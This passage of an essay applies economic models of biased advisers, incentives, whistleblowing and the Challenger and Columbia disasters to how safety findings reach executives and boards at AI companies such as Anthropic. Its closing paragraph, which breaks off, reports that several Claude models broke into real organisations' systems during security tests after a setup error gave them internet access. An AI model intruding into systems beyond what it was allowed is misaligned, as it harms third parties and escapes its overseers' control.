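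Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the board sees which test the staff chose and that the staff can't hide or distort the result. If staff could misreport the result, they would claim a pass every time, and the board would stop listening. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, examine advisers who announce their test publicly but see the result privately, and find that their reports can still be informative. That depends less on whether the two sides rank the options alike than on how each side's gains vary with the facts. So staff who always want more access than the board does may still be worth listening to, if they want it much more for a safe model than for a dangerous one.

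Staff can also decide how hard to look for information. According to *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), an adviser who has to work for her information, out of the listener's sight, will pass on everything she learns, because she wouldn't spend effort finding out something she planned to withhold. A team that deliberately avoided looking into something may therefore truthfully say yes when a director asks, "Have you told us everything?" The director would do better to ask what the team left unstudied.

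An executive gets better advice if she can see what the team chooses to investigate. In Deimen and Szalay's *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2018), an expert decides how much to learn about what is best for him and how much about what is best for the decision-maker. She sees what he studies but not what he finds, and she discounts his advice if he studies only his own interests. When the two are likely to disagree sharply, that discount hurts him so much that he prefers to learn exactly what would be best for her and to stay partly ignorant of what would be best for himself. Taking his advice then works better for her than letting him decide, which is another exception to Dessein's result. Deimen and Szalay have in mind an in-house consultant whose requests for files the firm can monitor, and they say that advice would work badly if he could study in secret. A test plan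 that the safety team gives the board before testing starts would serve the same purpose as monitoring those requests.

### A second adviser

An executive who distrusts one adviser might ask another. Krishna and Morgan (2001) analysed this for two advisers who both know the facts and speak in turn, the second having heard the first. If both want more access than she does, she does no better by consulting both than by consulting only the less biased one. The second adviser doesn't correct the first one's exaggeration because it favours him too.

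If the second adviser wants less access than she does, consulting both always helps. He is glad to correct the first adviser's overstatements, because doing so moves her towards what he wants. But she can't rely on him completely, since he would also like to dispute a true report, and one round of advice never gets her the whole truth. Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate, in which the first adviser can reply, sometimes does.

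The discouraging part of this result depends on the advisers reporting one after the other. Suppose instead that both want more access, know the same exact number, and report it separately, and that the executive always acts on the lower report. Neither adviser wants to go below the truth, and neither can gain by exaggerating alone, because the executive would use the other's figure. Both therefore tell the truth. They could still mislead her by agreeing beforehand to add 0.05 each, which would not be hard for colleagues who talk regularly.

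Krishna and Morgan also assume that advisers never make mistakes, so their model omits the most common reason for a second opinion, which is that the first adviser may be wrong. A second evaluator with the same bias might still notice a broken test, and that could be worth more than anything the model measures.

The second adviser can also relay the first adviser's reports to the executive. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one. If the two officials have opposite biases, the minister can get more useful information this way than from the junior directly, because the junior gains less by exaggerating when he knows the senior will blur what he says. For some degrees of conflict, this arrangement works better than delegation. A cautious safety lead above an eager team might have the same effect, but an equally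 eager manager would not.

### The chief executive as adviser to the board

A chief executive who reports to her board has a stake in what it decides, and part of that stake is her job. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Adams and Ferreira analyse a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors her. If she tells the directors more, she gets better advice, but she also gives them the information they need to interfere. An independent board monitors more intensively, so she may tell it less. They conclude that a board friendly to management can be the best choice, because the chief executive tells it more.

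The bargain only works if the chief executive wants the directors' advice. Experienced directors may well have useful advice on a merger or a new market. But most can add little to what her own research staff tell her about whether a test result rules out a dangerous ability, so she gives up little by keeping quiet, however friendly the directors are. OpenAI's former directors complained that they learned of ChatGPT's launch late or from outside the company. Their complaint doesn't show whether the chief executive was avoiding a strict board or simply saw no use in consulting it.

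Adams and Ferreira's "best" also means best for the firm. A friendly board that hears about a danger and does nothing about it may be good for shareholders on average, but the people who would be harmed have no say in the arrangement.

AI may make chief executives need directors even less. In their working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025, revised August 2026), Ferreira and Li model a chief executive who finds a business problem she may not be able to solve. She can take it to the board, but asking for help suggests that she isn't very able, and the board may replace her. To get her to ask, the owners choose a board that will sometimes keep her even when it could find someone better.

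A chief executive who can consult an AI adviser privately and almost for free solves more problems without the board, so she has less reason to ask it anything. To encourage her to consult the board again, the owners make it even friendlier to her. She becomes harder to remove, and the owners pay her less because her job is safer, which leaves her no better off. The firm loses value. If the AI mainly makes her better at her own work, the firm may gain overall, but the board still monitors her less. Giving the directors AI as well helps somewhat, but it would reverse the effect only if AI improved their abilities much more than hers.

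Ferreira and Li offer a theory and have not tested it on actual boards. They cite a survey in which chief executives used AI more often than other executives did, and experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know". The participants gave more answers, got them right less often and felt more confident in them. If chief executives react the same way, some will fail to consult their boards because they don't notice that they need to, rather than because they want to keep their jobs.

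### How honest people are in practice

All these models assume that people say whatever serves them, but experiments show that many don't. Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory and found that advisers passed on less information as their interests moved away from the listener's, as *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) recounts. The theory predicts this decline, but the advisers still revealed more than it predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) lists several studies with the same finding, even where the two sides met only once and the adviser had no reputation to protect.

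The largest body of evidence comes from experiments in which people report something only they can see, such as the roll of a die, and earn more for some reports than for others. Abeler and colleagues (2019) combined ninety papers, covering about 40,000 participants in 47 countries. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) reports that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

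It's hard to know how much of this carries over to a safety team. The stakes in a laboratory experiment are small compared with a career. More importantly, a person who rolls a two and reports a six knows he has lied, whereas an evaluator who calls a borderline result "below the threshold" can defend that judgement to herself and to others. A dislike of lying should therefore do more to keep factual statements honest than to keep conclusions honest. An executive can use this by asking questions that someone could answer misleadingly only by telling a plain lie. "Did the model ever do this, in any run?" is better than "Are you comfortable with the risk?"

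Listeners also depart from the theory. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites some studies in which listeners gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted messages too heavily. The executive in the worked example makes neither mistake because she knows the adviser's bias and corrects for it exactly. An executive who is too trusting could do worse, even though her advisers are more honest than the model assumes.

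The other objection is that the models exaggerate the conflict, because many safety staff want what the board wants. People often take these jobs because they worry about the same disasters. If the adviser in the example has no bias, he can report the exact number and the executive can believe it. With a bias of 0.01, he can credibly make seven different reports, and her error falls from 0.016 to about 0.003.

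But the executive has to know that the safety lead shares her aims. If she wrongly suspects him of bias, she will discount an honest report and restrict a safe model. People with the same aims can also read the same evidence differently, as Anthropic and METR did with the Opus 4.6 survey. A safety lead who is more optimistic than the executive about what a test score means will recommend more access than she would choose, just as he would if he had a stake in the release, and he will sincerely tell her he has none.

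## The rewards and pressures on safety staff and their managers

A company partly decides how biased its safety staff are, because it chooses how to pay them, whom to promote and whom to blame. Economists have described several ways these choices distort people's work or their reports, and most of these can happen without anyone being corrupt.

### Effort follows measurement

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A bonus for a measurable task leads them to spend more time on it and less on the rest. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects what the test leaves out.

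Suppose an evaluator divides a 40-hour week between finishing the tests on the launch schedule and looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Her manager can count only the finished tests. She cares about both tasks equally, and her satisfaction from each grows with the square root of the hours she gives it. On a fixed salary, she spends 20 hours on each. If a bonus doubles her satisfaction from the scheduled tests, she spends 32 hours on them and 8 on looking for new dangers.

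Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed salary can be best when an important part of a job is hard to measure. This works only if people would do some of that work without extra pay, which seems likely for people who chose safety work. They also recommend giving tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different people. By that reasoning, the person responsible for the launch date shouldn't also decide when testing is finished.

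Deadlines can do the same damage even when no bonus is at stake. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that the delay had let staff draw out the model's abilities better. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Staff may still end up rushed. The company acknowledged in the filing for its stock-market listing that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

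### Reporting what the boss already believes

A chief executive who can't measure the quality of an evaluator's work might judge it by whether the findings fit her own impression. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that this gives staff a reason to find out what she thinks and repeat it.

Suppose a chief executive's hunch about whether a model is dangerous is right 70% of the time, and a careful test is right 80% of the time. The model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and her mistakes are unrelated to the test's. She rewards evaluators who agree with her hunch. An evaluator who doesn't know her hunch does best by testing carefully and reporting honestly, because the test result will match her hunch 62% of the time. But once he can guess her hunch correctly more than 62% of the time, he does better by reporting his guess. If he always guesses correctly, his report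 only repeats her hunch, which is still right 70% of the time, but she becomes more confident in it. She has also paid for a test that didn't affect his report.

In Prendergast's model, a firm can get more honesty by weakening the reward for agreeing with a manager, but staff then have less reason to work hard. It would also help if chief executives withheld their opinions until the results were in. That is difficult for someone like Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who publishes essays on the dangers of AI.

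Anthropic's recruitment may have the same problem. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, the company reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The answer the interviewer hopes for is easy to guess, and some candidates reportedly pay more than $4,000 for private coaching. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would not be happy.

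### Being wrong in company

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why managers who care about their reputations may copy each other even when their own information points the other way. Suppose two evaluators report in turn on whether a model is dangerous, and observers think each has a 50% chance of being good at the job. Good evaluators all read the evidence the same way and are right 80% of the time, while bad ones guess. The table shows how likely observers think it is that the second evaluator is good once the truth comes out, if they assume both evaluators reported what they believed.

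| | First evaluator was right | First evaluator was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second evaluator was right | 65% | 53% |
| Second evaluator was wrong | 13% | 46% |

A member of the safety staff who disagrees with a colleague barely improves her reputation if she is right and badly damages it if she is wrong. She may therefore repeat the colleague's conclusion even when her own results contradict it.

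This depends on good evaluators making the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, a wrong report would leave the second evaluator at 29% whether or not her colleague was also wrong, so she would have no reason to follow him. AI evaluators often use similar tests and methods, so shared mistakes seem plausible. A safety lead is in the second evaluator's position when she calls her company's model dangerous after rivals have released models with similar scores. If the first person to speak was alarmed, following can also spread alarm.

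The executive can collect written opinions before anyone sees anyone else's. A questionnaire like Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 can do this, provided the answers are counted before anyone contacts the people whose answers differ from the rest.

### Favours between the checker and the team

The people being examined may also be able to reward the examiner. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1986) analysed an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the worker that the owner would want to see, and can hide it but can't forge it. The worker would pay to keep it hidden, so the owner has to make disclosure worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would offer for silence.

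The team that builds a model can reward favorable evaluations without giving the evaluator money. Evaluators may need early versions of the model, computing time and help with bugs from that team. The team can answer requests faster for an evaluator who has written favorable reports, or consider him when it has a good job to fill. If this goodwill is worth $50,000 to him, a $20,000 reward for reporting a damaging result won't outweigh it.

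A larger reward for reporting dangers might help, but it is risky where the evidence needs interpreting. The supervisor in Tirole's model can't invent evidence, but an evaluator who earns a bonus for every danger he finds can describe a borderline result as a danger. The company could instead give evaluators their own computing budget and guaranteed access to models, so that they need fewer favours.

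### Reasons to overstate a danger

Safety staff can benefit from finding serious risks, even though bonuses for doing so are unusual. A team that finds a serious risk has a better case for more staff and computing time. Its members may win respect from colleagues who worry about AI, and attention outside the company.

A company may not mind a safety warning that also makes its product look capable. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) recalls that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The finding was a good reason for caution, but it also showed customers that the model was very capable. Executives can't judge whether a warning is true by its marketing value.

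Evaluators also tend to be more cautious when they would be blamed more for a missed danger than for a needless delay. Suppose a missed danger would cost the company 20 times as much as a needless delay. The company should delay whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If the evaluator would get 100 times as much blame for the missed danger, she will recommend delay at anything above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Her excess caution will rarely be discovered, because nobody learns what would have happened if the company had released the model on time.

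Doctors behave in a similar way. In *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians*, Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. These doctors worked in the specialties that patients sue most, during an insurance crisis, and reported their own behaviour. The survey shows that the pressure is common but gives little evidence of how much unnecessary caution it causes.

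Events probably determine whether AI staff feel more pressure toward optimism or caution. Before a launch, the drawbacks of a delay are obvious while the danger is hypothetical. After a public accident, staff are reluctant to approve the next model. A director who always corrects for optimism will therefore sometimes make an overly cautious conclusion even more cautious.

### Evidence from banks and auditors

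Banks also employ people to restrain profitable colleagues. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. The score covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was.

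Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it and better profits and stock returns. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by the average return on a bank's shares on its worst 5% of days. Higher scores were also linked to lower tail risk over the period from 1995 to 2010.

The study can't fully separate the risk officer's influence from the bank's attitude to risk. A bank whose directors disliked risk might have hired a powerful risk officer and made safer loans regardless of who held the job. The score also combines several features, so it doesn't show which ones to copy. Bank risk officers can learn from long records of frequent losses, whereas AI safety staff have no record of past catastrophes.

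The evidence on auditors comes from experiments, which are better at isolating a cause. In one experiment described in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002), students read the same information about the sale of a fictional company and played the buyer, the seller or an auditor for one of them. At the end, the auditors privately estimated the company's value and earned more the closer they came to impartial experts' estimates. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did.

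In the other experiment, 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those asked to imagine that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules than those asked to imagine that an outside investor had hired them. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found the same agreement between public statements and private judgements, and concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

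None of these auditors had a real client, colleagues reviewing their work, or a lawsuit to fear. Review and the threat of lawsuits might reduce the bias in practice. But real clients pay fees for years, which might increase it, and a few minutes of pretending was enough to shift people's judgments in the laboratory. The private estimates matter most because a rule against lying can't correct a safety lead who has sincerely convinced herself that the optimistic conclusion is right.

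### What Anthropic's staff own

Safety staff at AI companies often own part of the company whose releases they assess. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, NPR reported that its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in combined equity. CNBC based the estimate on share counts in the company's filings with the US securities regulator, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

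Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) counts 1.77 billion stock options with an average exercise price of $2.91 and more than a billion restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, usually on condition that the employee stays. At the listing price of $83, the options would be worth about $142 billion net of the exercise price, and the stock units about $90 billion. These figures exclude the seven founders, who hold $19 billion to $20 billion each.

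Anthropic's own figure is lower because it covers less. The company disclosed paper gains of $119 billion on options at the end of September, when its figures imply that it valued a share at about $70. Of those gains, $73 billion had vested, meaning staff had worked long enough to earn them, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. At the end of June, the gains were $98 billion, and half had vested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

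*Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) gives the widely quoted average of $44 million per employee, which is $232 billion divided by 5,300. Most employees have less, because early staff hold far more than recent ones, and former employees may hold some of the options. The filing doesn't list what individuals own. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that more than half of the staff hold over $10 million each.

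Suppose a safety evaluator holds $10 million in company shares, and delaying a release would lower the share price by 5%. The delay would cost her $500,000, more than the top base salary of $405,000 that Anthropic has advertised for senior software engineers. But she would have trouble seeing the effect of her own work in the share price. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 as the whole market fell, so the same holding lost about $1.7 million for reasons unrelated to her tests.

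No comparable figure exists for OpenAI, which has delayed its own listing. When it restructured in October 2025, it said that current and former employees and investors together held 47% of the company, but it did not give a separate figure for employees. OpenAI's employees have no daily share price to watch, but they depend on the company for chances to sell their shares, such as the sale of about $6.6 billion worth that month.

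Staff's financial dependence on their company can also discourage them from criticising it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity. It dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

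### Do shares make staff careless or careful?

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if staff make safety decisions that hurt profits, the stock price will react and investors will have reasons to press the company. On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident in its models and "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

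The better reply to Tallarita is that shareholders suffer when safety fails. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's filing warned investors that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and business. Employees whose wealth depends on the company's value in five years should want to avoid a scandal next year. Staff who can buy an $83 share for $2.91 have almost as much to lose as ordinary shareholders. Their options therefore hardly encourage gambling, as options often do when holders gain from success but lose little from failure.

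Owning shares gives staff a reason to avoid disasters that would ruin Anthropic, but not a strong enough one, because a share's value can't fall below zero however many people are hurt. Suppose releasing a model now would raise the share price by 5%, unless it causes a disaster that makes the shares worthless. An employee who cares only about the expected value of her shares would want the release if the chance of disaster were below 4.8%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi remarks that the company's shares and bonds would perform identically if it killed everyone.

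Most people are more careful than that with their life savings. If she has $10 million in shares and $500,000 elsewhere, and each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her, she would accept a risk of only 1.5%. This is still far more than the public would accept for a catastrophe, and the risk she would accept rises if she sells shares. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's 2026 results. With 45% sold and the money safely invested, she would accept 3.4%.

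Selling shares also has a benefit, since an employee with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign over a bad decision. Unvested shares make resigning harder. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few employees had left Anthropic, because they knew what they might give up, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

Many people at Anthropic plan to give away much of their wealth, but this may not remove the bias. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company donates three more for each share pledged. If an employee pledges $1 million in shares, her chosen charities stand to receive $4 million, and a 5% fall in the share price would cost them $200,000. She may find it easier to justify protecting the charities' money than her own.

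Anthropic treats shares as a source of bias in some roles. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who elect most of its directors as "financially disinterested". Its safety framework requires external reviewers, and everyone above them in their own organisation, to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The framework's governance rules do not set this condition for the Responsible Scaling Officer or the staff who draft the risk report.

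### Changing how safety staff are paid and protected

After the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Forum (2009), a group of national regulators, recommended that banks pay their risk staff independently of the business areas they oversee. A bank can do this by not basing the risk officer's bonus on the trading desk's profits. This separation is harder at an AI company because nearly everything depends on the same few models. The company could exchange the shares of the few people who approve safety conclusions for cash or a diversified fund. That would be expensive, and if it left the safety lead much poorer than her colleagues, she might lose some of the standing that Ellul and Yerramilli associated with safer banks.

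Another option is to defer part of the safety manager's pay for several years. The company could cancel the deferred pay if a later audit found that she had left out a result or overstated how many tests the staff had run. Audits can find such faults within the deferral period, whether or not anything went wrong with the model. But the threat of losing pay might also make her fill every report with trivial caveats.

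A separate reporting line addresses the career pressures. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. The comparison has the same weakness as Ellul and Yerramilli's, since cautious banks may have preferred that structure. Separation also has drawbacks, since evaluators who work apart from the model's developers receive fewer favours from them and probably hear less informally about what is going wrong.

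Reporting to the board means little if the chief executive can dismiss the person who does it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2015) therefore recommended that a bank remove its chief risk officer only with the board's prior approval, and generally announce the removal publicly. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its safety lead. The rule would also protect an incompetent or needlessly alarmed lead, but the board could still remove that person after hearing both sides.

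### Ways to raise a concern

Staff who think a manager has hidden a problem need a way to report it to someone else. Under Anthropic's framework, employees can report suspected breaches of the framework anonymously and choose who receives the report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

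Anthropic revised its detailed reporting policy in February 2026 and published the revision in March. The new version adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, analyzed the policy as first published and pointed out that it covered only breaches of the safety framework and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not made public.

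That scope excludes many of the disputes an executive most needs to hear about. The officer has the right to interpret the framework, so an evaluator who thinks the officer read an ambiguous result too generously may have no breach to report. Her better option is to object when Anthropic solicits internal criticism of the draft risk report, because that criticism goes to the directors with the approved report. At least 200 employees also see the final report without redactions, so several people could notice if it left out an important objection.

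California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and update officers and directors every quarter.

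The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator clearly qualifies, but a salesperson or an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers breaches of the law. The act also requires "reasonable cause" to believe in a substantial danger, which is easier to show with a concealed test result than with a disagreement about what a published result means.

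Legal protection may not be enough to get employees to report problems. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person claimed to have been fired, forced out or moved to different duties as a result. Financial rewards seemed to encourage reporting. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. California's act offers no such reward. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees, but reporting may put millions of dollars of her unvested shares at risk.

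## How findings change as they pass up a hierarchy

Safety staff would have to summarize what they know even if they owned no shares and feared nobody, because an executive can't read thousands of test transcripts. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described how people often pass on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it, which they called "uncertainty absorption". The recipient can decide how far to trust the sender but can rarely check the conclusion itself.

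March and Simon expected more doubt to be lost, and closer to the source, when the evidence is complex and the organisation lacks words for it. AI test results fit that description well, so a lot of the doubt about them may disappear several levels below anyone who can refuse a release. March and Simon also noticed that people come to treat their organisation's categories as facts about the world. For example, once someone rates a model "low risk", colleagues start to describe the model itself as low-risk.

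### From a range to a green mark

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests whether a new model could break into a well-defended network without help. She puts the chance at "5%, plausibly 1% to 20%, if the test drew out full ability". Three colleagues then shorten her estimate for the board.

| What the next reader receives | Why somebody shortened it | What the reader can no longer ask |
|---|---|---|
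| "About 5%" | Her manager has one line for each test | How wide is the range? What if the test missed something? |
| "Low" | The safety lead's form offers low, medium or high | Is it 5% or 0.5%? Who decided where "low" ends? |
| A green mark on a slide | An assistant has ten risks to fit on one page | Did anyone measure this, and does anyone disagree? |

None of them wanted to mislead the board, and each could defend the change. But suppose the evaluator put the risk at 5% if her test had drawn out the model's full ability and 25% if it hadn't, and thought there was a 30% chance that it hadn't. Her overall estimate would be 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25%, or 11%. Her manager cut the "if" to save space and reported 5%, less than half her overall estimate.

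The board can't work out the overall risk from green marks either. Ten independent risks of 5% give a 40% chance that at least one of them happens, while ten risks of 0.5% give about a 5% chance, but both sets would appear on a slide as ten green marks.

Shortening a finding can also exaggerate a danger. If "medium" on the form had covered everything above 4%, the same three colleagues would have produced an amber mark, and the board might have delayed the release because of the form's cutoff.

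### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed in one of the booster rockets. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission (1986) to investigate, and most of what follows comes from its report.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA managers. The engineers expected the overnight cold to make the O-rings about 20°F colder than on any earlier flight. The worst leak of gas past a seal so far had occurred on the coldest flight, at 53°F. Thiokol recommended not launching below that temperature.

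Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, challenged the evidence, since gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's charts couldn't answer him, because none of them compared damage with temperature across every flight. The seven flights with damaged O-rings ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, the pattern was plain:

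| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later used the flight records to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

*Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), co-written by Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, defends the engineers against criticism of their charts. It says they did not have the temperature data for a complete chart. They argued mainly from the physics of rubber, which is slower to spring back and close a gap when cold. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, only that the cold was "away from goodness". His concern was sound, but he couldn't put it in the form his audience accepted.

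Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about half an hour. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend the launch, and one of them signed a fax to NASA. The fax said colder O-rings would take longer to seal but called the temperature data "not conclusive". It presented its reassuring points as an "engineering assessment" and did not mention that the engineers still objected.

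Two senior NASA officials, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, had final approval of the launch. Neither knew about the teleconference, because the managers who had taken part considered the matter settled and did not report it to them. The Rogers Commission found that the people who decided to launch did not know of Thiokol's first recommendation or of its engineers' continuing opposition.

### Columbia and the last line of a slide

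During the launch of another shuttle, Columbia, in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a mathematical model of debris hitting the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) estimated that the foam had about 400 times the volume of the pieces that engineers had used to calibrate the model.

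Crater predicted that the foam would go all the way through the tile. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in past tests. But those tests used small debris, so the engineers had no evidence that it would also overestimate the damage from a piece this large.

One of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which suggested that the real damage would be smaller than predicted. Its last lines noted that the foam strike was "significantly outside of test database", and compared 1,920 cubic inches of foam with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Someone who read only the title would have been reassured, even though the last lines gave reason to question the use of Crater.

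The manager who heard this presentation then gave the senior mission managers a short oral summary, saying that the tiles might have significant damage but that the analysis didn't point to a burn-through. He left out the comparison of sizes. The mission managers also turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing from orbit. The investigators observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

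Columbia broke apart during its return on 1 February, and all seven crew died. The foam had made a hole in the wing's leading edge, which is not made of tile. The engineers had assessed that part with a similar calculation based on tests with ice.

### Misconduct or gradual acceptance?

One explanation of the Challenger disaster is that managers behaved badly. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer". For six consecutive flights, NASA's Lawrence Mulloy had also waived a formal restriction on launching with the O-ring problem.

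In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find misconduct. Her explanation for the disaster was the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept something their own standards once ruled out.

The original design allowed no damage to the shuttle's O-rings. When they came back damaged from the second flight, in 1981, engineers studied the damage, found a margin of safety and kept flying. They then accepted similar damage on later flights because they had seen it before, and when worse damage appeared, they studied and accepted that too. Gas had burned a third of the way through one O-ring, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, objected that the O-rings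 weren't designed to burn at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong.

Each safe shuttle flight seemed to confirm that the decision to launch had been right, but safe flights are little proof of safety, as are years without an accident at an AI company. Even with a 4% chance of disaster on every flight, the shuttle would have had a 38% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster.

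The Columbia disaster supports Vaughan's account over one that blames bad individuals, because almost the same thing happened 17 years after Challenger under different managers. NASA's design rules did not allow foam to hit the shuttle. Yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions with usable pictures, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

Vaughan's account explains Thiokol's reversal less well. The engineers told everyone on the call that the cold was outside their experience, and their company changed its advice within an hour or so of its customer's complaints. That looks more like pressure than habit. Vaughan would reply that habit shaped the pressure, since managers who had accepted O-ring damage for years demanded unusually strong proof that this flight was different. Both explanations can be true of different parts of the story, but they call for different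 remedies. Protecting dissenters helps against pressure, but it does nothing when nobody dissents because everyone has got used to the problem. In that case, somebody has to compare current conditions with the original standard rather than with exceptions accepted since.

AI companies also revise their standards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to be AI that can "significantly help" the people making them. The threshold is now AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models might significantly help people make these weapons but did not meet the new threshold.

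This could be a sensible correction, because "significantly help" is vague, but it could also be the start of what Vaughan described. A director who reads "below the threshold" in two successive reports won't know that the threshold has changed unless somebody tells her. If told, she can ask whether the company would have accepted the new definition before its models came close to the old one.

### How Anthropic's account of its test incidents changed

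In 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. They had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. Anthropic had to decide whether this was mainly a mistake by the people who ran the tests or a failure of alignment, meaning that the models hadn't acted as their developers intended.

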